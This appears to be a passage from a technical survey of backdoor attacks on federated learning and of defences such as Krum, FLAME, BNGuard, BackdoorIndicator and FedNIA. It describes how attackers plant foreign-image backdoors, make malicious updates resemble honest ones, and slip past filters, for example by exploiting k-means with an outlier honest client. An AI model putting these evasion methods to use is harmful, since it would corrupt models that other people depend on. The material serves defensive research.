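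### The link to adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model gives a wrong answer. Informally, Wang and colleagues' main theorem is that a model vulnerable to adversarial examples is also vulnerable to backdoors.

This is the theorem mentioned earlier, in which changing one layer's weights plants the attacker's answers and leaves those on genuine samples unchanged. It also limits how large that change must be. If the attacker has m rare inputs, and altering each by at most ε would already produce the attacker's label, then some new weights W′ achieve this with

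‖W′ − W‖ ≤ ε√m / ρ

The number ρ is the smallest singular value of the matrix whose rows are the samples' activations at that layer. It is close to zero when one sample's activations are nearly a weighted sum of the others'. With the W′ used in the proof, the layer responds to each rare input as it used to respond to the adversarial example, a slightly changed copy of that input. The later layers then receive the same values as they would have for the adversarial example, so they give the same wrong answer.

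Ruling out such backdoors would therefore also mean ruling out adversarial examples, which Wang and colleagues call a major open problem.

The theorem covers fully connected ReLU networks whose layers have weights of norm at most 1. It also requires ρ to be above zero, and another conference reviewer doubted that this holds in practice, because the activations of real networks tend to be highly correlated. The condition is also doubtful because it requires independent rows, which are possible only if the layer's input dimension is at least the number of samples, meaning more than 50,000 for the CIFAR-10 training set. The condition is easier to meet with a few hundred samples, but then the theorem guarantees unchanged answers only on those samples.

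Wang and colleagues also prove that checking whether a network agrees with a given function on every input is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that always works. This worst-case result doesn't rule out detecting the backdoors that attackers plant in practice.

### Defences in the original tests and in later ones

Krum and Multi-Krum worked well against the data-only version of the attack on CIFAR-10, because training on the rare images made the malicious update unusually long and both rules tended to reject it. Limits on update length slowed the attack but did not stop it. An attacker who also controls the training software can keep the malicious update close enough to honest clients' updates to pass every defence in the paper.

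Dao and colleagues found less protection. The table shows their average success rates over the last 30 rounds of the attack.

| Rule | CIFAR-10 | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 46.6% | 91.6% |
| Median | 50.7% | 88.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 57.3% | 93.0% |
| Krum | 32.5% | 96.5% |
| Limit on update length | 46.8% | 93.8% |
| Robust learning rate | 2.8% | 0.0% |

Only the last rule, which reverses the change to a weight when too few clients agree on its direction, nearly eliminated the backdoor by the end of training. But on CIFAR-10 the backdoor's success rate reached 100% in at least one earlier round. The rule also reduced accuracy in training without any attack, to 27.9% compared with 74.8% for plain averaging.

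Krum's failure on FEMNIST contrasts with the original CIFAR-10 result. Dao and colleagues also tested Multi-Krum as a detector, giving it the number of malicious updates in each round. On CIFAR-10, 83.5% of the updates it rejected were malicious, but on FEMNIST only 2.1% were. A tenth of clients were malicious, so rejecting updates at random would have done better. The poisoned updates apparently looked more typical than those of many honest writers.

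*FLAME* groups updates by direction, discards the outliers, scales down the largest of the rest and adds noise to the global model. In *FLAME*'s test, this cut the backdoor's success rate from 42.8% to 4.0%, while accuracy on the ordinary task fell from 84.3% to 79.3%. When Dao and colleagues reran the defence on CIFAR-10, *FLAME* caught only 7% of the malicious updates, and the backdoor's success rate was 58.0%, higher than with no defence. The set-ups differ in several ways, and it is unclear which difference caused the failure. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) argues that each kind of defence works against different backdoors, and reports that no attack defeated its three best combinations of defences in worst-case tests.

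### Honest clients with unusual data

Filters can also remove the clients that would correct the error. Wang and colleagues divided the Southwest images among the attacker and ten honest clients, then counted how often each rule accepted their updates. Krum never chose any of the eleven, although random selection would have picked one of the ten honest clients in about one round in twenty. Multi-Krum accepted them only when several took part in the same round. Adding noise to the global model weakened the backdoor but lowered accuracy on correctly labelled Southwest planes more than on CIFAR-10's own planes.

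A second test measured fairness as the model's lowest accuracy on any client's data divided by its highest. Wang and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 at random among 90 clients and gave one honest client 588 extra, correctly labelled pictures of planes from another airline, WOW. Krum rejected the attacker but also this client, and the model then did badly on WOW planes. Without a defence, the ratio was higher, but the model learned the backdoor.

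This second test is weaker evidence than it appears, because Krum keeps only one update per round. Even a random choice among some 90 clients would probably have missed this one in all 50 rounds. The extra pictures also doubled the client's dataset, and the paper's measurements show that clients with more data send longer updates. The results for Multi-Krum are more convincing, because it discards only about as many updates as the assumed number of attackers.

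Later work has found the same conflict with other filters. In the benchmark by Dao and colleagues, *FLAME* flagged 39.3% of updates in rounds with no malicious client. *FedPCA* traces the conflict to the training error, which is high both for clients with rare data and for clients with wrong labels. When it added a robust method to one designed for fairness, both groups lost influence.

*FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a form of training that deliberately enlarges the updates of clients with high error, so that the model works better for them. A filter based on update length rejected 22–36% of the honest updates with the highest error. The paper's own filter uses 20 trusted images per class to compute the update that each class alone would cause, then checks whether a client's update could be a mixture of these. It rejected at most 9.7% of the same honest updates and removed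 86–99.8% of the malicious ones.

This helps a client that holds an unusual mix of classes, but it may not help one whose images are unusual for their class. The theory behind the filter assumes that a class looks the same at every honest client. A client with images of Southwest planes breaks that assumption if the trusted set contains only ordinary planes. The seven attacks in the tests did not include rare-image backdoors.

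## Handwritten digits in an object classifier: a foreign-image backdoor and how to detect it

Wang and colleagues expected a server to detect wholly foreign images more easily than rare real ones. In *On the Out-of-Distribution Backdoor Attack for Federated Learning*, Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025) built a backdoor from foreign images and found that this was true only if the attacker did not try to hide.

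The attacker collects images unrelated to the task and gives them all the same task label. Each malicious client replaces part of its genuine data with these images and trains on the mixture. In the main experiments, the task was to classify photographs from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and the foreign images were handwritten digits from MNIST, which might all be labelled "truck". Replacing 30% of a client's images was often enough for its model to learn to give digits the chosen label.

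The experiments had 20 clients, usually four of them malicious. By a hand calculation, dividing CIFAR-10 evenly gives each client 2,500 images, and the four malicious clients together train on 3,000 digits, only 6% of all the images.

### The plain attack stands out

Digits look nothing like CIFAR-10 photographs, so a client that trains on them sends an unusual update. On CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum accepted only 5.5% of the malicious updates and FLAME only 4.5%. When the attackers also amplified their updates, both filters rejected every one. But the filters also rejected many honest updates. Even against the attack without amplification, Multi-Krum accepted only 61% of the honest updates and FLAME only 71%.

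A variant of the attack made to resemble honest updates got past plain averaging and all eight defences in the comparison. The paper gives detailed accuracy figures only for this variant, and the table shows those for plain averaging. The attack success rate is measured on MNIST test digits.

| Task | Malicious clients | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate | Accuracy after removing every malicious client |
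|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 91.9% | 91.8% | 99.0% | 91.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45% | 91.9% | 91.8% | 100.0% | 90.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 71.1% | 71.1% | 97.6% | 69.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 45% | 71.1% | 70.5% | 98.9% | 66.3% |

Accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set cannot reveal this backdoor because the set contains no handwritten digits. With 20% of clients malicious, the attack changed accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, or 13 of 10,000 test images, which could easily be due to chance.

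The last column shows a bigger problem with filtering clients by validation accuracy. Removing every malicious client lowered accuracy more than the attack did, because 70% of those clients' images were genuine and correctly labelled. Selecting clients only for the highest accuracy would therefore have kept the attackers. On CIFAR-100 with 45% of clients malicious, the attack lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, and removing all the malicious clients lowered it by 4.8.

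A high attack success rate also needs a baseline, since a classifier gives every input some label. *Coward* (2025), which proposes another backdoor detector, notes that networks tend to sort OOD inputs into arbitrary classes with high confidence, so even a clean model might put many digits in the attacker's class. With all malicious clients removed in the 20% setting, the CIFAR-10 model put 5.9% of the digits in that class and the CIFAR-100 model put none there. The rates near 100% therefore come from the attack.

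### What the backdoor could do in use

A model that labels digits as trucks does harm only if it receives digits. Xu and colleagues consider systems that constantly encounter foreign objects, such as a traffic-sign classifier in a car. Earlier backdoors for such systems often relied on a small patch that someone has to stick on a sign and that a road crew may remove. House numbers and trees, which could trigger a foreign-image backdoor, are already beside the road and would not look suspicious.

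They tested this idea on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, using house numbers from SVHN as the foreign images. With the concealed variant, the model classified 94% of house numbers as the attacker's class under Multi-Krum and 96% under FLAME. Accuracy on real signs was at least 95% in both cases.

If the attacker's class were a speed limit, a car could mistake a house number for a new speed limit. How often this would happen depends on the rest of the system. Many systems first search the camera image for regions that look like signs and classify only those, which would exclude most trees and probably many house numbers. The experiments skipped this step and gave each house number directly to the classifier.

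### The record that batch normalisation keeps

The proposed detector, BNGuard, relies on batch normalisation, a kind of layer that many image networks use to make training faster and more stable. During training, the layer takes each number the network computes, subtracts its mean over the current batch and divides by its standard deviation:

output = (x − batch mean) / √(batch variance)

*Normalization Layers*, in the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a batch with the values 2, 4, 6 and 8. The mean and variance are both 5, so the outputs are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The values 102, 104, 106 and 108 give the same outputs, because the layer removes any common offset.

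In use, a network may have to classify a single image, which has no batch to supply a mean. The layer therefore keeps running averages from training. With a common default setting, it updates them after each batch as follows:

new running mean = 0.9 × old running mean + 0.1 × batch mean

The running variance works the same way. A client normally sends both statistics to the server along with its weights, so the server gets a rough summary of the client's inputs without receiving any images. BNGuard uses this summary in each round.

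1. The server reconstructs each client's model from its update and finds the first batch-normalisation layer. This layer has one running mean and one running variance per channel, where a channel is the output of one filter.
2. It reduces them to four numbers: the average and the variance of the running means across channels, and the average and the variance of the running variances.
3. It divides the clients into two clusters according to these four numbers, using k-means, a standard method that keeps the squared distances within clusters small.
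4. It discards the smaller cluster and averages the updates in the larger one.

The last step assumes that fewer than half the clients are malicious, but the server doesn't need to know how many there are.

### An example with average pixel values

Suppose, for simplicity, that the layer received raw pixel values between 0 and 1. The table gives hand calculations from the datasets' means and standard deviations, averaged over the three colour channels. Each mixture contains 70% CIFAR-10 images.

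| Client's images | Mean pixel value | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 0.473 | 0.063 |
| With 30% MNIST | 0.371 | 0.097 |
| With 30% Fashion-MNIST | 0.417 | 0.089 |
| With 30% SVHN | 0.467 | 0.056 |
| With 30% CIFAR-100 | 0.475 | 0.065 |
| With 30% uniform noise | 0.481 | 0.069 |

MNIST digits are mostly black, so adding them to a client's training set lowers its mean pixel value by about a fifth. They also raise the pixel variance by about half, partly because the client now has two very different groups of images. K-means would easily separate the 16 honest clients, with means near 0.473, from the four malicious ones, with means near 0.371.

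SVHN has nearly the same average brightness as CIFAR-10, and the variation between honest clients with different classes could hide the shift of 0.006. Airplanes against a bright sky and frogs on dark ground probably differ by more than that. But the first batch-normalisation layer usually follows a set of filters, which respond to colours and edges as well as brightness. A filter that subtracts blue from red averages about 0.045 on CIFAR-10 and −0.035 on SVHN. The mixture averages 0.021, less than half the average for an honest client.

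Uniform noise also has an unremarkable brightness, but its neighbouring pixels are unrelated, whereas those in a photograph are usually similar. The output of a filter that responds to edges would therefore vary far more on noise than on photographs, and BNGuard should detect this if enough filters behave that way. Xu and colleagues did not test random images.

Flipped labels should be much harder for BNGuard to detect. The first layer's statistics depend on the input images and the first layer's weights, and the labels affect neither at the start of a round. A client that relabels its cats as dogs gets the same mean and variance from its first batch as it would with the correct labels. After that, the wrong labels gradually change the filters, so the statistics can differ from what correct labels would give, but probably by much less than foreign images would shift them. This is an inference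 from how the layer works, because the paper tests BNGuard only against foreign images.

### How well BNGuard worked

Xu and colleagues define the false positive rate as the share of malicious updates that the server wrongly accepts. Li and Dai, in *BackdoorIndicator* (2024), use the more common definition, the share of honest updates that the server wrongly rejects. FLAME's false positive rates of about 63% in the first paper and 44% in one test in the second are therefore not comparable.

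The following table shows the share of malicious updates that each method accepted when four of 20 clients used the concealed variant.

| Task | Foreign images | Multi-Krum | FLAME | BNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 60.5% | 63.3% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | 60.5% | 64.8% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 67.3% | 66.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 78.3% | 89.0% | 3.5% |
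| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 80.0% | 91.0% | 3.3% |
| Traffic signs | Fashion-MNIST | 20.5% | 34.8% | 0.0% |
| Traffic signs | SVHN | 89.5% | 94.5% | 1.5% |

With BNGuard, the attack success rate never exceeded 9.9% for Fashion-MNIST or SVHN, about the same as random guessing among ten classes. Because SVHN is so close to CIFAR-10 in brightness, its results matter most and suggest that the filters do pick up differences in colour or texture.

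BNGuard also kept the attack success rate low when clients had different mixtures of classes. With MNIST digits in the CIFAR-10 task, the rate was 6.7% under mild skew and 8.7% under extreme skew, compared with more than 99% for FLAME in both cases. Under extreme skew, however, the model was less accurate on genuine images with BNGuard (72.2%) than with FLAME (75.9%). BNGuard may have discarded some honest clients whose classes the others lacked, but the paper does not report how many it rejected in that test.

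In a larger test, the server picked 20 of 100 clients per round. When the data were divided at random, the older filters also worked, with attack success rates of 8.3% for Multi-Krum and 10.3% for FLAME, compared with 8.6% for BNGuard. Xu and colleagues attribute this to malicious clients overfitting their smaller datasets, which makes their models stand out more. When the data differed between honest clients, Multi-Krum and FLAME failed almost completely, while BNGuard kept the rate at 9.8%.

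BNGuard caught the most malicious updates when it used only the first batch-normalisation layer. Averaged over three settings, it accepted 1.5% of malicious updates with that layer, 51.6% with a middle layer, 54.9% with the last and 53.3% with all the layers together. The first layer is closest to the pixels, and later layers transform the inputs in ways that can hide where they came from. Adding the other layers presumably added noise that obscured the signal from the first.

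Xu and colleagues also conclude that the clustering method makes little difference. Most of their results support this, but DBSCAN, an alternative to k-means, accepted 36% of malicious updates on unevenly divided CIFAR-100 data and none in the other two settings. The choice of network also mattered somewhat. On CIFAR-10, BNGuard accepted no malicious updates with VGG16, but with MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, it accepted 8.8% and the attack success rate was 13.3%.

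### Where BNGuard would fail

BNGuard can't work on a network without batch normalisation, and designers of federated systems have a reason to avoid it. *Rethinking Normalization Methods in Federated Learning* (2022) compared several kinds of normalisation on CIFAR-10, divided unevenly among 100 devices, and found that layer normalisation worked best. *The Non-IID Data Quagmire of Decentralized Machine Learning* (2019) suggests group normalisation, which in one test reached 79.2% accuracy on non-IID data, as high as on IID data. Both alternatives compute the mean and variance separately for each image and keep no running averages for BNGuard to inspect. Some systems use batch normalisation but leave its statistics on the client, which hides them from the server, as secure aggregation would.

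Honest clients with unusual images are harder to handle. *Hybrid Batch Normalisation* (2025) points out that running statistics are meaningful only if the data share a similar distribution, which is usually not the case in federated learning. BNGuard's tests on skewed data varied which classes each client held, but every genuine image came from the same dataset. The tests did not include an honest client with a faulty camera, night-time photographs or scans on white paper.

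Such a client could protect the attackers. Suppose the simplified example has four malicious clients with a mean of 0.371, 15 ordinary honest clients with a mean of 0.473, and one honest client with a mean of 0.70 because it photographs objects against a white background. K-means looks for the split with the smallest sum of squared distances from each client to its cluster's centre. Separating the four attackers leaves a sum of about 0.048, while separating the client with white backgrounds leaves about 0.033. The server would therefore discard that one honest client and accept all four attackers. BNGuard uses four numbers instead of one, and the others might prevent this, but the server can only tell which cluster is larger, not which contains foreign images.

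K-means also returns two clusters when there is no attack, so the server discards the smaller group of honest clients in every round. All the BNGuard results come from runs with attackers, so they don't show how much this harms the model.

Foreign images can also resemble the task's data too closely to be easily detected. In the example, a client with 30% CIFAR-100 photographs has a mean of 0.475 and a variance of 0.065, both very close to the honest clients' values. The two datasets contain similar small colour photographs, so colour and edge filters would probably also show little difference. Xu and colleagues did not test any pair of datasets this similar. Their attackers also did not know which defence the server used, so the results do not cover an attacker who prepares for BNGuard.

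### Foreign images planted by the server

Li and Dai provide independent evidence that changes in training data shift these statistics. In a centralised test, they planted one backdoor, stopped training on it and planted a second with the same target label. The first seemed to fade, but much of it returned when they restored the running means and variances from before the switch. The backdoor was still in the weights, masked by the changed statistics.

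Their detector uses this persistence. Before each round, the server trains the global model on a small set of its own foreign images with random task labels. For a CIFAR-10 task, it uses 800 CIFAR-100 images. Honest clients' training tends to erase what the model learned about these images, because nothing in the clients' data supports it. A client that trains a backdoor with the label "truck" tends to preserve the model's answers for the server's images labelled "truck". After restoring the saved statistics, the server rejects any client model that still gives the assigned label to more than 95% of the images in one class.

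This method requires no genuine task data and can reveal which label the attacker chose. In the CIFAR-10 tests with one attacker, it caught between 17% and 99% of malicious updates, depending on the backdoor and on when the attack began. It also rejected between 15% and 41% of honest updates. *Coward* offers a likely reason for these false alarms. An honest client's model may put most of the foreign images in one arbitrary class, which looks just like a preserved backdoor. The backdoors in these tests used pixel patterns, blended noise, unusual scenes and rare images, but not images from an entirely different dataset.

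### Feeding noise to the clients' models

*FedNIA* (Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif, 2025) examines how a client's model responds to random noise. The server needs neither task images nor batch normalisation. In each round, it does the following:

1. It generates 100 random inputs and feeds them to the global model and to every client's model.
2. For each model, it records the activations in every layer and averages them over the 100 inputs.
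3. It trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on the global model's average activations.
4. It feeds each client's average activations to the autoencoder and measures the reconstruction error. A large error means that the client's model responds differently from the global one.
5. It discards clients whose error exceeds the mean error by more than two standard deviations, then applies FedAvg to the rest.

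The autoencoder has a separate part for each layer of the client's network, which keeps a layer with hundreds of units from dominating an output layer with only ten. One version of the paper reverses the final inequality. As printed, it would make the server keep only the suspicious clients.

The earlier two-weight model, with score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, shows why noise can be a useful probe. Suppose three clients start from the weights (2, 0) and each takes one training step with a learning rate of 1. Each number in a noise input is a random draw between 0 and 1, so it averages 0.5.

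| Client's sample | New weights | Score on the genuine input (1, 0) | Average score on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | (2.119, 0) | 2.12 | 1.06 |
| Flipped label | (1.119, 0) | 1.12 | 0.56 |
| Foreign, no overlap | (2, −0.5) | 2.00 | 0.75 |

The genuine input reveals the flipped label but hardly distinguishes the foreign sample from the genuine one. Noise reveals both the flipped label and the foreign sample because it overlaps with every direction in the input, including the one the task does not use. A deep network is more complicated because changes in different weights can cancel out when the server averages the activations.

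Hallaji and colleagues tested FedNIA on EMNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 2% to 20% of clients malicious. In the attacks that flipped labels or distorted images throughout, the malicious clients corrupted every sample they targeted. The researchers report accuracy mainly as curves, but they also test whether the methods' rankings differ by more than chance.

| Attack | What the client changed | FedNIA's rank |
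|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Added a small pattern to images of one class and changed their label | First, but not clearly ahead of RFA |
| Targeted label flipping | Changed the labels of chosen classes, such as 1 to 7 | First, clearly ahead |
| Untargeted label flipping | Changed labels at random | First, but not clearly ahead of FLAME |
| Sample poisoning | Distorted genuine images and kept their labels | First, clearly ahead |

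RFA is a robust rule that replaces the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Under untargeted label flipping, most other methods lost accuracy quickly as the share of attackers grew, while FedNIA's accuracy stayed fairly high. The gap was smaller for sample poisoning on EMNIST. On EMNIST without an attack, FedNIA learned more slowly than plain averaging at first but later caught up.

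FedNIA's main advantage over BNGuard is that it can detect flipped labels. Wrong labels change the weights throughout the network, and therefore the activations, even though the client's input images stay the same. However, FedNIA needs more computation than BNGuard, because the server must run every client's model on the noise and retrain the autoencoder in each round.

Its cut-off also limits how many attackers it can remove. In any set of numbers, at most a fifth can lie two or more standard deviations above the mean. The server can therefore never discard more than 10 of 50 clients in a round, even if 20 are malicious. Lowering the cut-off to one standard deviation raises this limit to half the clients, but Hallaji and colleagues found that it also caused many more false alarms. With three standard deviations, the server missed many more attackers. Their tests stop at 20% malicious clients,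 the point at which the default cut-off is no longer guaranteed to remove them all.

The paper lists extreme data imbalance and attackers who adapt to the defence as open problems. One version describes the clients' data as non-IID but also as drawn at random for each client, which normally gives clients similar data. If the data was similar, we could learn little from those results about honest clients with unusual images.

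The tests also contain no foreign images, since the sample poisoning distorted genuine ones. A client that trains on MNIST digits labelled "truck" might still respond normally to noise, because a network with enough capacity can learn to recognise pen strokes without changing much else. Running FedNIA against the attack by Xu and colleagues would show whether this happens, and adding real images from several unrelated datasets as probes would show whether noise is the best choice.
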